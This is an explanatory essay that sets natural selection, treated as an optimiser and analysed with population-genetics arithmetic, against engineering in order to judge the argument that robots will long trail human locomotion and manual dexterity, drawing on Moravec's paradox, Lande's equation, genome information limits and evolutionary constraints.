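# Natural selection as an optimiser, and whether robots will long lag behind human physical skill

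## The argument that robots will lag behind human bodies

Natural selection is the process by which inherited differences in survival and reproduction change a population of organisms over generations. Over hundreds of millions of years, it has produced animals that run, climb and handle objects with great skill, all without a designer. Robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. Engineers design them, and began linking them to computers in earnest only in the 1960s. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this difference that robots will lag behind human movement and manual skill for a long time. Their forecast depends on claims about both biology and engineering, so a reader can accept parts of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

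### Natural selection as an optimiser

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard summary of natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited. It has three conditions: individuals in a population differ in body or behaviour, those differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce, and parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do so too. Biologists call the expected number of offspring an organism leaves its fitness, so the conditions amount to differences in fitness that parents pass on. While these conditions hold, variants with higher fitness make up more of each new generation, new variation arises among their descendants, and the process repeats.

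Natural selection does not require competition for scarce food, or even animals. Lewontin pointed out that two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster. He also described experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let an enzyme copy molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube. Copying errors produced variants. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows copying, the original molecule doubled in number every 4.1 minutes and a resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. If the two start in equal numbers and the ingredients last, after 41 minutes the original has doubled 10 times and the variant 20.5 times, so the variant outnumbers the original by 2^10.5, or about 1,450, to one. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so resistance gave no advantage.

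An optimiser here is any process that repeatedly changes a design and keeps the changes that score better on some measure. Natural selection fits this definition. Its measure, which nobody chooses, is fitness in whatever surroundings the organisms live in. Strength, speed and skill count only so far as they raise fitness. In *Adaptation*, Lewontin (1978) described the modern view as one in which the outside world sets "problems" for organisms to "solve" (his quotation marks).

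Caribbean lizards show how much the measure can depend on where an animal lives. After two hurricanes struck the Turks and Caicos Islands in 2017, the biologist Colin Donihue and colleagues found that the surviving lizards had larger toepads, which help them cling, than the population did before the storms. The next generation's toepads were just as large, according to WashU's *Hurricanes twist evolution in island lizards*, a university news article. Yet *No evidence of predicted phenotypic changes after hurricane disturbance*, a study of a shade-dwelling species in Puerto Rico, found no support for the related prediction that hurricanes favour longer forelimbs and smaller bodies. It suggests that limbs that wrap around a stem help less in a forest, where the trees are thicker, and that gusts are more dangerous on a tiny island, where they can throw a lizard into the sea.

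### How engineers design

Engineers begin with a chosen goal. They work out candidate designs on paper or in a computer model, build the promising ones, test them and revise. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist François Jacob (1977) objected to comparing evolution with this process. He observed that an engineer foresees the product and has materials and machines made for the job. A good engineer's products also come close to the best that the technology of the day allows, whereas Jacob judged evolution to be "far from perfection". If he had to compare natural selection with a person, he preferred a tinkerer, who makes something workable out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard.

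Taken alone, Jacob's contrast suggests that engineers would win, but he also thought selection does more than filter out bad mutations. Over millions of generations, he held, it combines mutations into patterns that work together and slowly produces new organs and new species.

Engineers also improve things by repetition. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 2008 Scientific American article, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec described how some factory robots had worked for years without a fault because engineers fixed the most frequent failures, then the rarer ones this exposed. This process is also an optimiser. People choose its score, and engineers can reject a bad design before anyone builds it or borrow a part from an unrelated machine. Natural selection has none of these freedoms, but it has had far more time.

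### Moravec's paradox

Early AI research gave people a practical reason to care how long ago human skills evolved. A program solved hard problems in mathematical logic in 1956, and another did college calculus in 1961. Only in the 1970s could robot programs see and move well enough to stack children's blocks into towers. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, described this odd order in "Uncommon Sense", a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*.

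The best-known statement of the observation is in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance from a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa, is now known as Moravec's paradox.

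Moravec's explanation was evolutionary: the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Deliberate reasoning, he argued, is "the thinnest veneer of human thought", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and works only because the older machinery supports it. "We are all prodigious olympians in perceptual and motor areas," he wrote, and so we mistake difficult tasks for easy ones. In *The Universal Robot* he added that the parts of the brain devoted to rational thought are poorly organised, and that people had not noticed how bad they were at reasoning because they had no competition. The history of calculating pi supports this. By 1873 William Shanks had spent several years calculating 707 digits by hand, but a mistake spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

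Moravec had been comparing the histories of robotics and life for some years. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) wrote that twenty years of robotics could hardly hope to rival the billion-year history of large life on Earth. He had seen the early years of robotics at first hand. The early systems that joined a camera to a mechanical arm worked only with bright blocks on a dark tabletop, and even then needed some luck to find and grab one.

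Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory, argued that evolution took longer to produce moving and sensing than language and reason because they are much harder. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) dates single cells to roughly 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and vertebrates to about 550 million, humans in something like their present form to 2.5 million, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks inferred that language and reason must be "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

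Brooks saw that the same dates could support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps evolution sped up because symbols were the crucial invention, in which case AI researchers could skip the slow part and start with symbols. He replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than robots built around direct sensing and action, but this was evidence about the machines of 1990, not about why evolution sped up. The dates also don't show how much of evolution's slow start, if any, was due to the difficulty of moving about. By Brooks's figures, nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years passed before there were vertebrates, and most of the time went on cells and simple organisms.

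Minsky reached a similar view of everyday skill, concluding from his work on a robot that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert set out to combine a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer into a robot that could build with children's blocks. *Easy Things Are Hard*, another section of the 1986 book, recounts that the job took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of the blocks, and others recognised the robot's own hand. When vision proved unreliable, the team added programs that used touch sensors in the fingertips to check that a block was where it seemed to be. Even the rule against pulling a block out of the tower to reuse it higher up turned out to be complicated.

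That conclusion does not depend on evolution. People will underrate the work their brains do when they pick up a cup if they cannot observe it, however old or new the skill is. Moravec's observation could therefore be accurate even if his evolutionary explanation is wrong.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the case for a long lag has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection has optimised animal bodies, and the control of their movement, for a very long time.
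2. Long optimisation yields designs that are hard to match.
3. Engineers lack an equally powerful process for building robots.
4. So robots will lag behind human physical ability for a long time.

The long history in premise 1 is not in serious doubt, but it does not establish how strongly selection acted on movement, since a trait can be ancient and make little difference to the number of offspring. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, therefore restates the argument in terms of "optimization pressure", which covers both how strongly and how long selection has favoured improvement in a trait. Evolutionary theory and field measurements like those of the lizards both bear on how great this pressure has been.

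Researchers can test premise 2 by comparing muscle with electric motors and skin with touch sensors, and by studying what the human hand can do that a gripper cannot. They can also check whether skills that evolved earlier have proved harder to build than newer ones. Arvind Narayanan writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested this, and he also doubts the evolutionary explanation. To "match" a body could mean reproducing its design or equalling its performance, and the second may be easy by other means even when the first is very hard. For example, a wheel does not copy a leg, but it does better on a road.

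Premise 3 concerns what engineers' own methods can do. The relevant evidence comes from experiments in which computers design robot bodies or robots learn to move by trial and error. In an interview for Web of Stories, Minsky suggested that researchers would progress much faster if they simulated robots as stick figures instead of building physical ones with motors. If he was right, the number of trials an engineer can run depends more on computing power than on workshops.

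The conclusion that robots will lag for a long time needs its own evidence, from trials of robots and from forecasts, because it doesn't specify how long. Moravec's 2008 article repeats the evolutionary explanation but predicts a fairly short lag, based on an estimate of the computation needed to match the brain. The circuitry of the human retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec estimated that each detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions, so matching the retina would take at least a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that circuitry, so he estimated that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. At the pace of improvement he saw, computers would reach that speed in 20 or 30 years, and he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual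 capabilities by 2040.

The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain converts into computer instructions at the same rate as the retina, and that suitable programs would follow once computers were fast enough. He thought that mechanical arms adequate for manual work already existed, and that the missing part was the brain.

### What "matching human physical ability" can mean

Physical ability includes locomotion and manipulation. Locomotion is moving the whole body from place to place, such as by walking, running or jumping. Manipulation is changing the position or shape of objects, usually with hands or grippers. Dexterity is skill at manipulation across many objects and tasks, including unfamiliar ones, so a robot arm that places the same screw all day has little dexterity, although it does this one task well.

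In 1984 Moravec considered mobile robots a harder problem than fixed arms. An arm on an assembly line meets nearly identical conditions each time, he reasoned, while a rover keeps encountering things its programmers did not anticipate. His rovers had wheels, so the difficulty came from the variety of their surroundings, not from the mechanics of walking. A race on a prepared course removes most of that variety, as a bare tabletop does for an arm.

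People who say that robots "match" humans may have different tests in mind, even for a single activity. One test is peak performance, the best result on one task under good conditions. Robots had met this test in running by late 2026, when they had beaten human records, but they were still slow and unreliable at ordinary handwork.

Breadth is the range of tasks one machine can do. Moravec's standard for it was a one-year-old, and Minsky's was a two- or three-year-old, whose "general physical competence" he found in no robot. Engineers often have good reason not to pursue breadth. Moravec explained that a method that handles frequent cases with maximum efficiency beats a more expensive general method that also handles rare cases but does the common ones less well. Engineers therefore fitted most robot arms with special grippers and vision systems that worked only in narrow settings. Such arms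 can outperform a factory's former workers at every station, even though none of them could do all the physical tasks that one of those workers does at home.

Reliability is how rarely a machine fails, and small error rates add up quickly. The Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle that Moravec's programs steered through obstacle courses until 1980, typically made about twenty moves of a metre each, and every one had to be accurate for the trip to succeed. If each move had gone right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the Cart would have finished only 36 per cent of its trips (0.95^20). Commercial buyers were stricter. According to Moravec's Scientific American article, they routinely rejected robots that ran flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs, though they would tolerate a failure after six months.

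Another obstacle is cost, which includes installation and upkeep as well as the price of the machine. Laying guide wires under a factory's concrete floor cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and permanently fixed the robots' routes. Later models steered by walls, doorways and bar codes, but a specialist had to tune the software for every stretch of the route. Although the robots worked as their makers had promised, most buyers lost interest when they saw the cost. In 2008 Moravec estimated that 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide.

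## How natural selection searches and how fast it improves a design

How much a few hundred million years of selection can improve a design depends on how fast selection works. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls selection "an iterative random search process". Mutations (copying errors in the genes) arise at random, and whether they last depends partly on fitness and partly on luck. Population geneticists can calculate how much each contributes.

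### How one improvement spreads

Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring than everyone else. This proportional advantage is the selection coefficient, s, so here s = 0.01. In a population of 10,000 animals, each with two copies of every gene, the new variant starts as one copy out of 20,000.

The variant will most likely disappear. In a population of steady size, an ordinary copy leaves one copy in the next generation on average and the new one leaves 1.01, but the actual number varies by luck. If it follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events, the new variant has a 36 per cent chance (e^−1.01) of leaving no copies. Its line dies out only if the line of every copy it leaves dies out. So the chance p that the line survives satisfies 1 − p = e^−(1+s)p, where s is the variant's advantage (here 0.01), and for small s, p is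 close to 2s. The variant therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives the same rule and points out that it doesn't depend on the size of the population.

Population size does affect how long the spread takes. The ratio of new copies to old ones grows by about 1 per cent a generation, and it has to rise from roughly 1:20,000 to 20,000:1. For a population of N animals, that is an increase by a factor of (2N)², which takes 2 ln(2N)/s generations, where s is the growth rate per generation. Here that is about 1,980 generations, or 50,000 years for humans at 25 years a generation. The variant is in the minority for the first half of that time. Yudkowsky's formula uses N instead of 2N and gives a similar result, about 1,840 generations.

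The mutation can take much longer to arise than to spread. Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per hundred million DNA bases (letters) per generation. At that rate, a particular one-letter change arises among 20,000 copies about once in 5,000 generations. Only one in fifty takes hold, so the average wait for a successful one is 250,000 generations. In a population of a million, the wait drops to 2,500 generations. Selection searches faster in large populations mainly because more mutations arise in them. In a population of any size, the wait is also shorter if many different mutations would have the same benefit.

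Improvements that depend on each other take longer still. In Yudkowsky's example, variant B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to animals that also carry variant A. While A is present in 1 per cent of the population, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent, so in practice B spreads only once A is common. He contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The contrast is fair for parts that are useless alone, but it leaves out that selection can spread thousands of variants in different genes at once, and that sex brings them together in the same animals.

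### The drift barrier

Luck still matters after a mutation's first few generations. Biologists call random change in gene frequencies genetic drift, and they measure its strength by the effective population size, Ne. This is the size of an idealised population in which chance would change gene frequencies as much as it does in the real one. It is often much smaller than the actual population. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* (Mallard, Afonso and colleagues, 2023) describes laboratory worms kept in populations of 10,000 and cites an effective size of about 1,000 for them.

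Even a variant with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 2N chance of taking over by luck. In an idealised population of 10,000 that is 0.005 per cent, so the variant with a 1 per cent advantage is 400 times as likely to take over. For smaller advantages, the standard formula for the chance of spreading to everyone is (1 − e^−2s)/(1 − e^−4Ns). When s equals 1/(2N), or 0.00005, the variant is only 2.3 times as likely to take over as one with no effect. At a tenth of that advantage it is 10 per cent more likely, while a variant that is harmful by the same amount is 10 per cent less likely. Advantages much smaller than about 1/(2Ne), a threshold called the drift barrier, therefore succeed or fail almost entirely by chance. Once the only mutations left to improve a joint or a reflex each add less than this to fitness, selection on single mutations has nearly stopped refining it. The barrier is higher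 in small populations, which large animals tend to have.

A trait that depends on many genes can still improve when each gene's advantage is below the barrier. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genetic sites, each with a better and a worse version. The organisms had one copy of each gene, which puts the barrier near 1/N, or 0.025, and the advantage at each site was only 0.01. Their result implies that each site had the better version about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Across all the sites, that is about 670 better versions per organism. Without selection, the average would be 500, with a typical deviation of only 16.

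### Lande's equation

Breeders have long predicted such traits without knowing the genes. They multiply the parents' advantage by heritability, the share of the variation that offspring reliably inherit. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* gives this rule as the breeder's equation. If the animals that breed have legs 10 millimetres longer than average and heritability is 0.4, their offspring's legs will be about 4 millimetres longer than the old average.

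The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended this to many traits at once in the 1970s. His equation is

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is a list of the population's average traits, such as leg length and body weight, and Δz̄ is how much each average changes in one generation. W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and ∇ ln W̄ is the selection gradient. For a single trait, *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines the gradient as the derivative of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to the trait's average, which measures how steeply fitness rises as the average rises. G is the genetic covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column per trait. Its diagonal entries are the heritable variation in each trait. The other entries are covariances, which measure how far two traits are inherited together, often because the same genes affect both.

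These covariances can make a trait evolve in the opposite direction to the one selection favours. Suppose that in a hypothetical lizard, leg length and body weight each have a heritable variance of 0.4, and their covariance is 0.3 because many genes that lengthen the legs also make the body heavier. Selection favours longer legs with a gradient of 0.1 and lighter bodies with a gradient of −0.2. Leg length then changes by 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.02. The legs get shorter even though longer legs would raise fitness, because selection for lighter bodies shortens them by more than direct selection lengthens them.

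Mallard and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on the movement of the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They measured seven traits, which were body size and the six rates at which a worm switches between standing still, moving forward and moving backward. Three populations lived in steadily saltier surroundings for 35 generations and then at a constant high salt level for 15 more. Measurements of the ancestral worms, especially those taken in the salty environment, predicted the overall direction in which the seven traits evolved. Individual traits did not always change in the direction selection favoured. One combination of traits accounted for about three-quarters of the heritable variation, and it aligned only partly with the direction of selection.

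Fifty generations is a short time, and the equation is less reliable over longer periods because selection and drift change G itself and unmeasured traits can affect the measured ones. The gradient also falls to zero once a population reaches a peak, after which more time brings no improvement. Erdil concedes that, in his own version of the evolutionary argument, a skill's long history matters only if selection had not already found the best design early on.

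### How far selection resembles machine learning

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error, calculates how the error would change if each adjustable number (a "weight") rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Lande's equation has the same form. Trait averages correspond to the weights, G to the step size, and the logarithm of mean fitness to the error, except that selection raises fitness whereas training lowers error. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the equation "literally gradient ascent". *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) likewise compares genes to a network's weights, and an organism's traits to the momentary states of the network's artificial neurons.

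Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes natural selection and most common training methods with one formula. The change is a slope multiplied by a matrix that rescales the step in different directions, plus a bias such as momentum, plus noise. For selection, the matrix is the population's covariance matrix. For Newton's method, a way of finding the top of a curve, it comes from the curvature at a single point. Frank presents this as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. The formula would fit a very poor optimiser as well as an excellent one, so the shared algebra is not evidence that selection is as effective as modern training.

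Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from random batches of training data, becomes a faithful simulation of evolution if one adds the right kind of random drift. The same is true of Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, after a change to its momentum term, which carries part of the earlier steps into the next one. But the proof covers only asexual populations, and almost all the animals that people compare with robots reproduce sexually.

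Selection and training differ most in how they get the slope. A training program uses calculus to compute it for billions of weights at once from a single network. In a population, the slope exists only as a statistical tendency, such as longer-legged animals tending to leave more young. Each animal supplies one noisy number, its count of offspring, which reflects its legs, teeth, immune system and luck combined. Each animal also lives only once, while an engineer can run the same network on the same problem a thousand times.

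Engineers also choose the step size, while selection can use only the variation that a population has. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) describes mathematically how selection stops when that variation runs out, until mutation supplies more.

The design that selection favours also changes as other animals evolve. A common reading of a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher is that mean fitness rises each generation by an amount equal to the genetic variance in fitness. According to a textbook quoted in *Maternal-Offspring Interactions*, this is often a good approximation but holds exactly only under restricted conditions. If an animal's surroundings include other evolving animals, its fitness may not rise at all. Gazelles that get faster gain no lasting advantage if cheetahs get faster too. Both still become better runners, so this competition can keep up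 the selection pressure on locomotion for a very long time.

### How much information selection can add

Another measure of selection's speed is the number of bits it adds to the genome each generation. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. DNA has four possible bases at each position, so fixing one of them takes two bits.

Early estimates of the speed of natural selection were low. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many animals must die, or fail to reproduce, for a better gene variant to replace an old one. The total was often about 30 times the number alive in one generation, and it hardly depended on the strength of selection. Most of these losses occur while the better variant is rare, because nearly every animal then carries the old one. Haldane assumed that only about a tenth of deaths depend on the animals' genes, which gave one replacement every 300 generations.

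Kimura (1961) showed in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* that, in his model, the bits of information a population gains are proportional to the fitness it loses while replacing its genes. With his value for that loss, 0.199, the rate is about 0.29 bits a generation (0.199/ln 2). He estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had gained about 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

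A simpler argument leads to a similar limit. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has picked one in eight, which amounts to three bits of information. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used reasoning like this to cap the speed of evolution and the amount of meaningful information in a genome, but then added a note that his own simulation of a sexual population did not match the result. In another programmer's version of the simulation, the amount of information a genome could hold scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues report a formula of the same form for populations in which mutations are frequent, so the simulation was probably right and the simple argument wrong.

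The simple argument leaves out sex. The physicist David MacKay calculated that a population relying on mutation alone gains at most about one bit a generation, but a sexual population can gain roughly the square root of its genome's size in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits a generation. Sex shuffles the parents' genes, so some offspring get more than their share of harmful variants, and their deaths remove many of those variants together. MacKay assumed that each gene contributes to fitness independently.

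Peck and Waxman (2025) call interactions between genes ubiquitous. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, they show how much these interactions can matter, using a standard model that starts from a random genome of 5 million bases. If no genes interact, selection changes about three-quarters of the bases and reaches the best possible genome. If every base affects the value of every other, evolution stops after about 17 improvements, with only one base in 300,000 changed, because any further single change would lower fitness. Both cases are extreme, but they show that a population can stop improving very early, however long selection continues.

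Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution away from what mutation and drift alone would produce. A population can gain at most k × N × C bits per generation, where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within it, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual. The older limits had no factor of N. They ignored the role of chance, which in effect assumes strong selection. Strong selection is inefficient because much of its effect is on how fast a variant spreads, not on whether it spreads. When selection on each gene is weak, a population can gain up to N bits from the same variation in fitness that would otherwise yield one.

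For humans, they assume an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, which allows 600 bits a generation. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify a tenth of the genome. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains. Some selection is also needed to preserve old information against constant mutation. Kimura's rate is 2,000 times lower. Neither figure was measured, and the gap between them comes almost entirely from different assumptions about the strength of selection. For the argument about robots, the newer bound removes one reason to think evolution was too slow to refine bodies well, but it does not show that evolution refined them well.

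### What the genome has room for

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. At two bits each, it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Erdil's figure of 400 megabytes is too low. The amount that matters may be much smaller. Peck and Waxman report that at least 7 per cent of the sequence is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there typically lower fitness. At two bits each, those bases hold 49 megabytes, about as much as the text of 80 English books. Peck and Waxman warn against taking this count literally. In their model with the most interactions, every base comes under purifying selection, although selection has altered almost none of them.

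The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That is nearly 17,000 synapses for every bit in the genome. Erdil compares the brain to an artificial network with one weight per synapse. At one byte per weight, the weights alone would take 100 terabytes, about 130,000 times the genome's capacity. A full list of which neurons connect would be even larger, because identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits.

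So the genome cannot list the brain's connections one by one, a limit Erdil calls the genome information bottleneck. He concludes that evolution shaped the brain's layout, the way it learns and some basic instincts, rather than setting the equivalent of a neural network's weights, and that most of the rest is learned from experience. The same genome also has to hold the body plan and the instructions for every other organ.

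The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but it can hold rules that generate many of them. A short program can print a billion digits of pi, and a short genetic rule such as "each cell of this type connects to the nearest cells of that type" might fix millions of synapses. However, no set of rules that fits in the genome can produce 100 trillion connections that are all independent of one another. Regular circuits that repeat along the spinal cord could therefore be innate in considerable detail, while the memory of how a particular front door sticks has to be learned.

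### Innate and learned movement

Newborn animals show how much a recipe can achieve. A foal usually stands within an hour or two of birth, walks soon afterwards and can run beside its mother within a day. It has had time to learn only a small part of this. Its first steps are bad and it improves with practice, but it starts with legs of the right proportions and nerve circuits that already produce something close to a gait. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour is largely inborn in this way. He accepted that the brain's wiring diagram is far too large to write out in the genome, and inferred that the genome holds a compressed version. In his view, animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains, rather than because their methods of learning are unusually clever.

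Erdil and Zador agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how much skill comes from experience. The answer probably depends on the skill. Human babies take about a year to walk, but their muscles and brains are still growing in that time, so the delay alone doesn't show how much they learn. Much handwork is more clearly learned. Nobody is born able to tie a shoelace or thread a needle, and these tasks are too recent for selection to have shaped a neural circuit for them. For such tasks, selection supplied the hand, its sense of touch, some grasping reflexes and a brain that improves with practice.

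Two optimisers therefore produce a skilled movement. Natural selection shaped the body and the learning system over many generations, and practice adjusts most of the connections within one life. Robotics has rough counterparts of both, since engineers choose a machine's body and training method, sometimes using artificial evolution, and training then sets the weights. Matching what people learn within a lifetime is not obviously out of reach. Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 arithmetic operations a second, or between 10^23 and 10^25 over the first billion seconds of life, which is about 30 years. He judged in 2024 that the largest AI systems already used more computation than that, as well as far more data. Since people were still better at many tasks, he inferred that the brain must have better algorithms, and a learning rule is compact enough to fit in a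 genome. His comparison fits language models better than robots, because written text is plentiful and recordings of skilled hands at work are scarce. Some of a robot's clumsiness may therefore come from a lack of practice and not from a worse way of learning.

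## What limits evolved designs and what limits engineered ones

Natural selection can only alter bodies that already exist, using materials that cells can make, so even hundreds of millions of years of it need not produce the best possible body. Engineers have neither limit, although they have others and have run far fewer trials.

### Old layouts and small steps

An early arrangement can persist long after it stops being a good one, which biologists call path dependence. The usual example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box. On the left side it branches off in the chest, loops under the main artery leaving the heart, and runs back up the neck. In fish the matching nerve takes a short route past the gills. As the ancestors of land animals evolved necks, the heart moved away from the head and the nerve, hooked around its artery, grew longer.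 In a tall giraffe the detour is about four metres. If signals travel at 50 metres a second, the detour delays them by 80 milliseconds.

The nerve could easily lengthen in small steps, but a shorter route would require it to grow on the other side of an artery in the embryo, which cannot happen gradually. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) argue that the early stages of an embryo are especially resistant to change, because an early error affects everything that develops afterwards. They also point out that humans are not optimally designed for standing upright, because much of the human body plan evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

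Evolution also requires every intermediate form to survive and breed, whereas an engineer can replace a piston engine with a jet without building working hybrids of the two. A population can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that any small change would make worse even though some large change would make it better. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest the human appendix as an example. Appendicitis often killed people before modern surgery, so a person born without an appendix would probably have had higher fitness. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so each step towards losing it may lower fitness.

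### Bodies that grow, and what they grow from

Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) note in *Why animals can outrun robots* that robots, unlike animals, need not grow from a single cell, repair their own bodies or carry everything they need to reproduce. A horse's legs, for example, have to carry it throughout its growth from foal to adult, whereas a robot's legs only have to work once they are finished.

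A human baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and walking upright limits how wide that canal can be. The brain also leaves less energy for muscle. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, it makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns.

Self-repair also has a drawback, because living tissue needs a constant blood supply, but the benefit is large. Animals can recover from broken bones, and many lizards and insects shed a body part to distract a predator and carry on without it. A robot's broken leg stays broken until someone replaces it, though the new leg is as good as the old one.

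Cells can make only some materials because genes specify proteins, which work in water and exert weak chemical forces. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of diamond. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy of the reaction that powers most enzymes. Some bacteria make microscopic metal crystals but cannot join them into a solid piece, so no animal has a titanium skeleton. Bostrom and Sandberg add that such a gap matters only if evolution could not get the same effect by another route.

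Animals also lack wheels that turn on an axle. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* counts only three times that a freely rotating wheel evolved. In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky names two, both microscopic: an enzyme that makes the cell's chemical fuel, and the tail that a bacterium spins to swim. A large living wheel would need blood vessels and nerves, which would twist and tear if they crossed a joint that kept turning. A partly evolved wheel would probably also work poorly as a leg.

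Animals may lack wheels simply because wheels would have been of little use to them. Pushing a wheel of radius r over a step of height h takes a horizontal force at the axle of √(r² − (r − h)²)/(r − h) times the load. This is 1.7 times the load when the step is half as high as the radius, and it grows without limit as the step's height approaches the radius. An animal on small wheels would often get stuck on ground covered with rocks and fallen branches. Engineers have wheels partly because they could make them, but also because people built roads.

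### Fitness is not strength or speed

Even without these obstacles, selection would not make every animal as strong and fast as possible. Stronger muscles need more food, which makes an animal more likely to starve in a bad winter. Peacocks are a more extreme case. A male with a plain tail would use less energy moving about but father few chicks, because females prefer extravagant tails. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that the species would be better off with a less burdensome signal, but no single male can switch to one without reducing his chances of mating.

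Gould and Lewontin repeat a hypothetical case of Lewontin's in which selection improves nothing. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays spreads quickly. The food supply stays the same, so the extra young die and as many adults survive as before. If predators then turn to the plentiful young, the population may even shrink. An evolving population can change its own surroundings, which can change which design is fittest. Metz (2008) concluded that treating selection as pure optimisation works only when this feedback takes a particularly simple form.

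### The dispute over optimality

Biologists nevertheless often predict what animals are like by calculating what the best design would be. John Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, defended the method in his 1978 article *Optimization Theory in Evolution*. The modeller has to specify which designs are possible, what quantity selection maximises and how offspring inherit the trait. Suppose that people can walk at a given speed with long or short steps, and that saving energy raises fitness. The model then predicts that they will choose the step length that uses the least energy, and on the whole they do. If the prediction had failed, a modeller would have revised the assumptions about what was possible or what mattered. Maynard Smith accepted that such a test checks the particular assumptions in the model, not whether nature optimises.

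Gould and Lewontin thought the way biologists explained traits as adaptations was too hard to refute. In their account, biologists divide an animal into parts and explain each one as the best design for some function. If a part looks poor, they call it a compromise that serves the whole, and if one explanation fails, they look for another of the same kind. Gould and Lewontin compared this to seeing the mosaics in the spandrels, the tapering spaces below a cathedral dome, and concluding that the builders made the dome to display them. Spandrels appear whenever a dome rests on rounded arches.

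One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a study of mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, and counted how often the returning male attacked the dummy and his own mate. The attacks declined over the three trials, and Barash argued that this was because a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin replied that the male might have recognised the dummy from earlier trials, which Barash could have checked by showing it to other males for the first time after laying. Another team repeated the study with a related species and found no attacks on mates. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, which would make not attacking mates adaptive too.

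Gould and Lewontin offered several other explanations for the form of a body. The tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* may have been a by-product of how its head and hind legs grew, whatever the animal then used them for. In other cases selection shapes a trait, but several designs work. On windy coasts, the land snail *Cerion* usually evolves a white, thick, squat shell. They identified two ways the shell becomes white, two ways it becomes thick and three ways it becomes squat, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Which combination a population has may depend on the form it evolved from. An engineer who copies an animal's leg could likewise be copying one of many adequate designs.

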